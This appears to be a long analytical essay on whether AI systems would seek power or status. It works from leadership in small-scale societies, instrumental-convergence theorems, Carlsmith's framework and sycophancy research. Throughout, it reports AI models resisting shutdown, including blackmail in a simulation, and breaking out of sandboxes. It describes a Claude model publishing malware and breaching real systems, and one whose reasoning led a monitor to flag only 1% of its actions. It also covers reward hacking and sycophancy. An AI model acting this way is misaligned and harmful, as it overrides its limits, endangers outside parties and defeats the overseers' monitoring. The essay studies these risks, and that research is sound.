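Most leaders did what was best for the group. The exceptions were leaders who both wanted dominance and could lose their position. They withheld useful information, excluded a highly skilled member, or kept a capable member from influencing the task. They stopped doing this when their group was competing with another group, presumably because they then needed capable people.

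A skilled follower could replace the leader, so excluding skilled followers makes the leader harder to replace. Withholding information has a similar effect. In later experiments, Case and Maner (2014) found that leaders of this type also limited communication among their subordinates and kept them apart, which makes it harder for subordinates to join forces.

These were short laboratory tasks without violence, so they provide little evidence of how common such leaders are outside the laboratory. They do show a drawback of levelling. The threat of removal restrains a leader who would otherwise exploit the group, but a leader who badly wants to stay in charge may respond by sabotaging the people most able to replace him.

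### What a leader needs from followers

A leader who needs willing help can't easily get it by force. The Comanche of the North American plains gave the leader of a raid absolute control over everyone who took part. Outside war, they prized individual freedom and considered leadership unimportant, so the raid leader's authority did not extend to the rest of life. When warriors can choose whether to join the next raid, its leader has to keep them willing to follow.

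A ruler who needs people's labour can sometimes compel it, so being needed does not by itself protect them. Some foragers of the Pacific Northwest kept slaves, who did valuable work but had little say in anything.

Stored food makes it easier to force people to obey. A ruler can seize little from a family that eats its berries the day it picks them. But a ruler can put guards on a winter's supply of dried salmon, feed the guards from it, and refuse food to anyone who disobeys. Leaving is also harder when it means giving up one of the best fishing places. Among the Tlingit of Alaska, who stored large seasonal catches of salmon, authority depended mainly on wealth, and high-ranking people competed by giving away or destroying goods at lavish ceremonies.

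Wealth and rank did not always bring the power to coerce, as five of the societies that Garfield and colleagues describe show.

| People | Wealth and rank | What leaders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nambiquara, Brazil | Egalitarian, with several competing leaders | Persuade, and keep followers by deciding well |
| Chinookans, north-western North America | Rigid classes, slavery, abundant fish and game | Lead free people by serving them, since kin groups could replace a chief |
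| Maori, New Zealand | Hereditary and very wealthy chiefs | Organise work and control the use of property, but not coerce |
| Tikopia, Polynesia | Each clan's chief owned its land | Punish people severely, though they rarely stepped into disputes |
| Bemba, Zambia | A royal lineage, and chiefs with complete economic and military control | Coerce without limit |

The Chinookans had abundance and inequality, but their kin groups could still act together against a chief. Bemba chiefs controlled the economy and the fighters, and people also credited them with ritual power. The archaeologist Timothy Earle, whose work Garfield and colleagues summarise, considers economic control the most important source of a chief's power, but thinks chiefs often need military force to secure that control and an ideology to make it seem legitimate.

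It is hard to isolate the effect of storage, because dense population, war and stored wealth tend to occur together, and each could strengthen leaders. Followers also sometimes hand over authority willingly. The Calusa of Florida, who fished all year round, accepted permanent, hereditary leaders who settled disputes and shared out the catch. Such an arrangement can begin by consent and continue after followers have lost the means to end it.

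### Conditions for voluntary deference

One condition can partly make up for another, as the Chinookans' power to replace a chief did for their rigid classes. In any group of agents, deference to a more skilled member is most likely to stay voluntary when:

- **Exit:** the others can stop following, or leave, without losing more than they would by obeying.
- **Combination:** they can communicate without the skilled member's control, trust one another enough to act, and are strong enough together to remove it.
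- **Mutual need:** it needs something from them that it can't take by force or produce for itself.
- **Replacement:** someone else can supply the same skill, and the others can judge who does it well.
- **Durability:** it can't abolish the other four conditions, for instance by monopolising a vital resource, excluding rivals or keeping followers apart.

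## Whether an AI would seek power without an evolved drive

A chief's ambition to rule may be inherited, and Zador and LeCun expect AI systems to lack it. Russell replied that control helps with almost any goal, so an agent could seek it without caring about rank. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, including power.

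### Control as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, quotes his prediction that AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their designers make them otherwise. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in a general form. He wrote that some aims would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The usual list of such aims includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

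Suppose one AI system forecasts the weather, another designs paperclips and a third raises money for a hospital. None of them can do its job once someone switches it off, and all of them could do it better with more computers. Their goals differ, but they have similar reasons to resist shutdown and seek more computers.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in simplified form. An agent moves between states, gets a reward in each, and chooses the moves that bring the highest total, with later rewards counting for less. Its goal is simply a list of how much reward each state gives. The power of a state *s* is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

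Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent has already received. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction at the front converts a total over future steps into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in a single state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average value of one such number. A running agent that can move to any of three states and stay there will choose the best one, so its power is 0.75, the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

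Turner and colleagues then count the goals that favor each choice. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can choose between shutdown and three other final states. There are 24 ways to give the four states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the agent does better by staying on. The theorem extends this to much larger sets of states. Roughly, if one choice leaves open every kind of option that another does, and more, the first choice is best for at least as many goals as the second.

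Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but offer little argument for this.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that agents would therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Similarly, an AI might pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the argument for catastrophe requires.

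The theorem does not close either gap, partly because its definition of "power" is mild. Under it, an agent that wants to save whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save whales. Whether that harms anyone depends on the goal and how the agent pursues it.

Counting states can also give strange results. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of linked states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland made up 12 of the 15 final states in the example above, it would contain the best one for 80% of goals, so most agents would go there and stay. If real AI systems behaved like this, the danger would be easy to solve. But they would probably treat Dreamland much like shutdown, and in that case the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

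The number of possible goals also does not show how likely each one is. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Of the 24 ways to reassign those four values among the actions, 18 rank a crime highest, the same 75% as in the shutdown example. But his upbringing did not pick his values at random, so he is not harmless by luck.

This objection succeeds if the theorem is used as a forecast. Its count of goals would predict behaviour only if training chose goals more or less at random, and developers train systems to avoid that. They may do it badly, but Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that anyone who thinks they will has to argue for that claim. The theorem cannot support the claim because it assumes almost nothing about developers.

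Even random goals might not lead to a takeover. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study how an agent with random desires would tend to act. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only three general tendencies: to keep options open, to keep one's present goals and to leave less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the tendency to keep one's goals, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do what its goals require. If that is right, keeping one's goals should be removed from the usual list of instrumental goals, but acquiring resources would remain.

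#### How badly training goes wrong

The case for power-seeking therefore depends on how far a trained system's goals differ from the intended ones. Small differences are common. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded when few dry tomatoes were visible, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the tomatoes. Another agent, trained to open chests, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

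He thinks such failures come from very simple systems and that language models understand too much about morality to fail catastrophically in this way. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

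This test shows what a model says when asked a moral question, which may differ from what it does during a task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's own models, persuaded itself to fix prices in a business simulation after earlier describing price-fixing as unethical. Fixing prices in a simulation is far from disempowering humanity, so Thorstad may still be right about catastrophe, but the case shows that an agent can know an act is wrong and still do it.

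### Whether AI systems have the right kind of goals

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry (2026) thinks the argument fails at an earlier step, because it confuses two meanings of "goal". He contrasts an animal, which keeps its goals in every situation and whose goals all rest on staying alive, with a chess program, which "wants" to win only within the game and will not resist if someone unplugs it one move before checkmate. Boudry proposes that developers give AI systems only goals of this limited kind, such as doing a task while they are running and subject to further instructions.

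Limits on time would help, because an agent that has ten minutes to finish a piece of code has little use for a plan that takes a month. But Boudry is describing what developers should build, and training may not produce it. His picture of language models sitting idle until someone asks a question is also out of date. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, models worked for between 10 and 34 hours in a single run without any messages from people.

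*Instrumental succession* similarly objects that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce instrumental drives. It argues that Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning already assumes either some self-interest or a fixed final goal. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent drive to appear by itself, but an agent that plans can seek power without one. A long task can serve as its goal until the task ends, and the agent can work out each time that money or access would help.

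#### Resisting shutdown

Some models have resisted being replaced. In one simulation, Claude played an email agent at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it. It also found evidence that he was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry regards this as role-play. He argues that the scenario was so full of hints that a system trained to continue stories would naturally continue this one with blackmail.

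A Human Progress reader then told Boudry about a study in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Boudry replied that the same models comply when the wording or framing changes, which one would not expect if they had a stable wish to stay alive.

Boudry is right that behaviour that varies with the situation counts against a stable wish to stay on. But instrumental convergence doesn't predict a stable wish. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, an agent that valued staying on only as a means should resist shutdown only until its task is done. Varying behaviour could therefore be either role-play or calculation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to change the story while keeping staying on equally useful, and then change how useful it is while keeping the story the same. If resistance changes with the story,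 Boudry's role-play explanation is better.

### When a bid for control is worth making

An agent that could use more power still has to compare the attempt with what it would get by cooperating. We can write the comparison as an inequality. The agent bids for control only if

p × G + (1 − p) × L > C

where *p* is its own estimate of its chance of success, *G* is the value it places on succeeding, *L* is the value of trying and failing, and *C* is the value of continuing to cooperate. If success is better than failure, this is the same as requiring *p* to be above (*C* − *L*)/(*G* − *L*).

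| Situation | G | L | C | It bids only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating brings little | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Cooperating brings a lot | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Cooperating brings little, and failure is costly | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Cooperating brings a lot, and failure is costly | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Cooperating brings a lot, and the agent dislikes what it would have to do to win | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | It never bids |

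Influence that people give freely raises *C*. Suppose an AI system wants a hospital's patients to recover quickly. If doctors ignore its advice, it gets little of what it wants, as in the first row. If they usually follow it, the system already gets most of what it wants, as in the second row, and needs much better odds before a bid for power is worthwhile. Prestige-like influence can therefore reduce the temptation to use force.

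Granting an AI influence can also make it less safe, because trust often comes with access. Suppose the system starts with *C*, the value of cooperating, at 0.2 and only a 0.1 chance of taking control, so it cooperates. The hospital then lets it manage staffing and supplies. Cooperation is now worth 0.5 to the system, but its chance of taking control has risen to 0.6, so trying to take control is now the better choice. Whether granting influence makes an agent safer depends on whether the value of cooperating rises faster than the chance of taking control.

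#### Carlsmith's framework

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses the same choice in an essay on when AI systems would seek power in dangerous ways. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, and would then have to live abroad under a false name. Carlsmith says her decision depends on four things, each corresponding to part of the inequality.

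| Carlsmith's term | For the employee | In the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rogue satisfaction | How much she likes her job and salary | *C* |
| Ambition | How much she wants $10 million and a life on the run | Raises *G* |
| Inhibition | How much she dislikes lying and stealing | Lowers *G* |
| Failure aversion | How much she fears getting caught | Lowers *L* |

To seek power without an evolved drive, an AI has to make plans and carry them out, consider plans that involve seizing power, and care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee has to meet nearly all of them. He is less sure that the agents' incentives will favour seizing power.

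Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argued that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate of the probability to more than 10%. He has since changed his emphasis, and now says that some of his previous work was too vague about instrumental convergence, because an agent can have some reason to seek power but much better reasons not to.

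Carlsmith thinks the classic argument looks strong mainly because it assumes an AI that could take over very easily. If the chance of success, *p*, is 0.99 and failure is worth nothing, an agent would try to take over even if cooperation already gave it 98% of what control would. Inhibitions would also protect people less, since an agent with many routes to power could probably find one that broke none of its rules. A slight preference for control is enough to motivate such an agent, but if its chances were poor, the details of what it wants and fears would matter a great deal.

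Societies prevent crime both by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors and employing police. Carlsmith calls the equivalents for AI "motivation control" and "option control", and thinks researchers have paid too little attention to combining them. The followers who could remove a bully in small-scale societies were using option control, because they lowered his chance of success and made failure worse for him.

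All of this assumes that the agent judges its situation reasonably well. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's earlier essay on these ideas, states this assumption explicitly. But an agent that overestimated *p* might make a bid that was bound to fail and still do a lot of damage. An agent that misjudged what it was doing, as several Claude models did in 2026, could also do a lot of damage.

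### Whether competition could breed a drive to dominate

AI systems might acquire something like an evolved drive if competition between them worked like natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it will work this way. As Boudry and Friederich explain, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences lead some to leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. In Hendrycks's argument, AI systems meet all three because developers keep and copy what works in successful systems and drop the rest.

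Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whatever agents help them beat their rivals, and writes that those agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". On this account, agents could seek power without reasoning that it would help them reach their goals, because those that didn't seek it would have been replaced by competitors that did.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. For many generations, breeders decided which dogs had puppies and often chose gentle, obedient ones, which made their descendants less aggressive. They think AI development is much more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people decide which systems to build, release and retire. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that what matters is which traits selection favours and who controls reproduction.

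Domesticated animals can be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision, selection would favour those that resisted shutdown and gathered resources, whatever anyone had intended.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that fierce competition between companies doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments regulate the industry. They admit that AI is a harder case, since it has many more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand much less of how it works. The comparison also depends on customers noticing the fault. Customers hear about plane crashes, but a company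 may not notice that its AI agent occasionally breaks rules to get good results, and may even reward it for them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which traits to select and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), a response to Boudry's criticism of that paper, they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test only the outward behaviour of very complex systems and will miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. Such copying is not yet evolution, but it could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

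Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs by their outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the disagreement is mostly about breeding. His comparison has a weakness, because a capable AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and behave accordingly until it has reproduced, which a dog can't do. Boudry and Friederich object that this is circular, since a system would hide its selfishness from its developers only if it were already selfish. That is a good objection to evolution as the original source of selfish motives, but it doesn't apply if the motive comes from somewhere else, such as instrumental reasoning.

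### What AI agents have done

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how capable agents respond to obstacles. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic looked for similar cases among its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three, and the September assessment added a fourth. In each, a model was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems.

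Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It tried to find money to pay for something it needed, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a real security company's database. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted steps like these, because the model pursued money and access only as means. The steps also count as power-seeking, although on a small scale and only for one task.

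#### What Anthropic concluded about motives

Anthropic found that the models were reckless, willing to cause harm to complete the task, and that their reasoning was biased, with evidence interpreted in whatever way justified carrying on. It found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task", coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight.

Part of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from points in the original record with some details changed. The three models Anthropic studied in detail differed considerably.

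- **Claude Mythos 5** kept writing that it was in a simulation, but stronger hints that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **An unreleased research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete copy. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** knew that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.

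Opus 4.7's response looks like the inhibition Carlsmith describes, because learning that it lacked permission made it less willing to attack. Mythos 5 either had much weaker inhibitions or was better at reasoning its way around them. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less. It broke into outside systems after trying and failing to end its own task. An agent with a strong drive to keep running would be unlikely to try to end its task.

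Anthropic's conclusion about motives is plausible but not certain. In July it said the models attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate the incidents.

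#### Tests of newer models

Anthropic then simulated these situations. In one simulation, a model could solve a security exercise only by going outside the permitted limits. The researchers counted the runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In another, it could finish ordinary technical work only by probing or breaking out of its closed environment.

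| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Tried to leave its closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These percentages are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the security exercise, the models did severe harm only after saying, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. We therefore can't tell how often they would harm real people, although Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was in some way fake.

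Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. That version reproduced a simplified form of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training can lead to much more serious misconduct in other situations.

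The inequality helps explain why models behave this way when given impossible tasks. A model that stops has failed at its task, so *C* is close to zero. If it expects no penalty for a failed break-in, *L* is close to zero too, and even a small chance of success makes the break-in worth trying. The models may not calculate anything like this, but training that rewarded only finished tasks could produce the same behaviour.

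Anthropic's remedy fits this explanation. It now trains models on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible and rewards them only for accepting failure, which in effect raises *C*. When it added more training of this general kind to a half-trained Mythos 5, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best. In the released Mythos 5, which didn't get the extra training, the score fell only to about 4.1.

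Anthropic had deliberately left some early training of this sort out of Mythos 5. It made two versions of the model, and the one without the training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference could have been chance. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, but it now thinks dropping the training was a mistake. This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since people compared two candidates and chose one. It also supports Müller and colleagues' warning about a trade-off between usefulness and control. Anthropic had full control over the choice and still picked the more reckless model, though it was selecting for convenience rather than dominance.

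Option control also had gaps. Anthropic checked whether a monitor that reviews the records afterwards would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Other safeguards, which Anthropic does not use in security exercises, would have blocked the attack.

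### Whether any agent wanted rank

Nothing in these cases suggests a wish for rank. Mythos 5 looked for money and access because they would help it finish the exercise, regardless of what anyone thought of it. The models did not try to make people obey them or to rise above other agents. These cases, like the Hugging Face break-in, are consistent with LeCun's claim that AI systems have no urge to dominate.

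The blackmail simulation comes closest, because Claude used a threat, a typical method of dominance, to keep its position. But it was trying to avoid replacement, not to gain a higher position, and Boudry may be right that it was acting out a familiar kind of story. If so, the simulation is better evidence about what models learn from human writing than about instrumental reasoning.

A wish for rank could also have gone unnoticed. Each incident involved a single model working alone, with no one to outrank or impress. After the first cases were found, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, but for unauthorised internet access, not status-seeking. Its new tests do not measure power-seeking directly either, because the forbidden step is always one that the task requires. A direct test would offer a model lasting control that its task did not need. A test for status-seeking would offer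 it a choice between a better result and more credit or authority over other agents, and a model that cared only about the task would always choose the better result.

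## How training could give an AI a wish for status

Claude Mythos 5 treated money and access as means of finishing its task, and an agent could treat rank the same way. Wanting rank for its own sake, as many people do, needs another explanation. Training might give AI systems that desire, even though they did not evolve it. Developers first train models to imitate text written by people, who care a great deal about status, and then reward them for answers that people approve of.

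### Where people's wish for status comes from

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that prestige-seeking and dominance-seeking in humans have different sources. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with built-in rewards, so that eating when hungry feels good and injury feels bad. One of these rewards, which he calls "approval reward", depends on how other people react to us. If Adam notices that Zoe is pleased with him, he feels good, and if she seems annoyed with him, he feels bad.

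Being admired is more rewarding when the admirer matters to the person being admired. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes attributes this to physiological arousal, the bodily alertness people feel when an encounter has high stakes. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about admiration from a four-year-old who idolised him.

On this account, nobody is born wanting status itself. Byrnes thinks status is too abstract for genes to specify, but that a simple brain circuit could detect another person's pleasure. A child who enjoys admiration learns what earns it, perhaps skateboarding or good marks, and comes to seek prestige for its own sake. The same reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow their friends' norms. Imagining approval triggers the reward weakly, which helps explain why people take pride in good deeds that nobody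 saw.

Byrnes traces dominance-seeking to a separate "drive to feel feared", which rewards a person when others show fear or submission. Evolution could have favoured it because an animal that others submit to gets food and mates without fighting. If the drives are separate, someone can have one without the other. Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths care little about approval but a lot about being feared. An AI might likewise learn to enjoy admiration but not intimidating people.

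This account is speculative. Byrnes calls it a sketch, and the groups of neurons it relies on are still hypothetical. But it specifies the kind of reward training would have to reproduce, one that depends on how someone else feels about the agent.

### What ratings reward

To train a language model on human ratings, developers first train a second program, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

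Adam's reward depends on his noticing that Zoe is pleased with him. But a language model in training usually has no contact with the rater, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A wish to be admired could produce such answers, but so could a habit of agreeing or a good knowledge of the subject. Byrnes therefore expects AI systems built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack approval reward unless programmers write it in. He thinks language models, however, show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people, because they imitate people.

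Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the obvious test case. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which users made simple remarks such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). Models also flatter people about their conduct. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test called ELEPHANT, in which 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did, on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with the user whichever side the user took.

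*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that training for approval "gradually internalizes agreeability as a latent objective". If so, models would have a motive at least related to the human wish for status. But ratings can make a model much more agreeable without giving it any such objective. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters slightly favour answers that match their own views, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training the language model against those scores amplifies the bias.

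A standard formula for this kind of training shows how large the effect can be:

odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × e^(r/β)

Here *r* is how much higher the reward model scores the agreeing answer than the correct one, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, *r* is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in the usual kind of reward model. The table shows how often the model would agree with a false claim after training.

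| Agreed before training on ratings | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

If raters mildly prefer agreement, training can turn a model that occasionally agrees into one that nearly always does, though the result depends heavily on how often the model agreed initially. The formula has no term for being admired.

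Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that it arises mainly while models learn to predict text and then to copy example answers, before they are trained on people's preferences. It adds that earlier researchers often blamed preference training without testing the idea. Other evidence is mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy*, one team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's models of that kind. A comparison of 17 models found that later training amplified it. Both sides could be right, because preference training can amplify a habit it did not create. But if most sycophancy arises before preference training, a learned wish for approval is a poor explanation of it.

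Models can even learn sycophancy from data that contains no flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned from preference data generated by pairs of teacher models. None of the examples showed a model agreeing sycophantically, so the students did not learn sycophancy by seeing flattery win approval. Even so, a student's rate of sycophancy closely followed the ratio between its two teachers' rates. Filtering out suspect examples did not solve the problem unless the researchers removed much of the data.

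### Why flattery need not be status-seeking

Studies of what happens inside models suggest simpler explanations for sycophancy than a wish for status. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of attention heads, components that move information between words, carries the user's opinion forward at an early stage. The opinion then biases which answer the model retrieves. Disabling those heads substantially reduced sycophancy and barely changed factual accuracy. This looks more like the user's opinion distorting the model's recall than like the model flattering the user to win favor.

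An earlier study cited in *A Rational Analysis* instead found sycophancy in late layers, where models override facts they have learned. This looks more like deliberate flattery, but it could also be habit, so neither result shows what purpose the agreement serves.

How models treat experts is better evidence. *Locating Sycophancy* cites a 2026 study in which a user's stated opinion reliably produced agreement, but a claim to expertise made almost no difference. People who want status care more about the opinion of someone important, as Byrnes's son did, so a model that wanted status should try harder to please a professor than a beginner. Models might ignore claims to expertise because they can't check them, but the result still counts against the status explanation.

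Sycophantic models also behave more like followers than like people with prestige. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners praise an expert, copy the expert's opinions and give way in conversation, and sycophantic models treat their users the same way. People sometimes flatter others to gain status, but they want something in return, such as credit, a promotion or preference over a rival. Measuring how often a model agrees can't show whether it wants any of these. Flattery may still bring the model influence, since *A Rational Analysis* also cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

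If ratings teach a motive, it might be a wish for the rating itself. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses systems that want things like reward or continued deployment. Such a system might value a high score from a machine as much as one from an admirer. Redwood points out that these systems often take little to satisfy, which makes them easy to bribe. Someone trying to seize power could offer them what they want.

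A real wish for admiration could be dangerous too. Among people of similar power, someone who wants admiration usually has to earn it. Byrnes warns that a vastly more capable AI might instead manipulate people into adoring it, or alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

### Characters learned from human text

The other route begins with learning to predict text. Knowing who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, because a boastful general and a shy gardener would answer the same question differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes.

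Under the persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model first learns to simulate many characters. Later training and the conversation itself determine which one it expresses (*R²A*, 2026). Developers aim for a helpful assistant, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes that character as assembled from fragments of many speakers and warns that it may inherit values nobody intended. Human writing includes many people who seek status, so a wish for status could be among those values.

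Several findings support the first part of this view, that the characters exist before developers shape the assistant:

- *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 stages in the training of one open model. Patterns of internal activity for four personas, including an evil one, appeared early and stayed stable.
- *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 275 roles, such as editor and jester, as directions in the internal activity of three models, and located the default assistant among them.
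- *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode emotion equally well before and after developers turn them into assistants.

This evidence shows that a character who wants status could be available, and that other training might bring it out by accident, but not that later training selects it. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model score its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the scores as its reward. All 60 runs turned out somewhat differently. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but afterwards one version called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Nobody had rewarded the model for grandeur, though a grand title is not a wish for rank, and Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project.

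#### Power-seeking that serves no further goal

Instrumental convergence concerns power as a means to other goals. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that persona selection and reinforcement learning can also make models tend to seek power even when it serves no further goal. For instance, a model might try to take control because it has adopted a character who would do so.

Taylor combines this with the uneven abilities of current models. They are very good at tasks with a checkable result, such as hacking, and much worse at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. A model could therefore succeed at a dangerous attack even if the attack was part of a plan to gain power with no plausible chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from agents that seek power rationally.

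An agent that values the attempt itself places a higher value, *L*, on bidding for control and failing. If *L* is 0.3 and continued cooperation is worth only 0.2, the agent makes the bid even if it has no chance of success. To stop it, people would have to make the harmful steps impossible, so Taylor recommends more emphasis on option control.

Taylor's three scenarios show how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is. Taylor's argument also concerns power more than rank, and a character could love control without caring about being admired or feared.

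### Agents that bought luxury goods

The clearest case of status-seeking behaviour in language-model agents comes from a simulated market. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) created 50 agents who played residents of Los Angeles, each with a life story and some money. The agents could bid for food, gadgets, clothing and accessories in five rounds of trading on each of five days. In one version, they then went on first dates with one another. Each agent learned of one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two talked for 80 turns. The other version had no dates.

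The researchers ran each version ten times. They also tried holding prices at their starting level and replacing real brands with invented ones such as the "Serrurier Juliette Handbag".

| Version | Status goods as a share of purchases | As a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, with dates | 35% | 31% |
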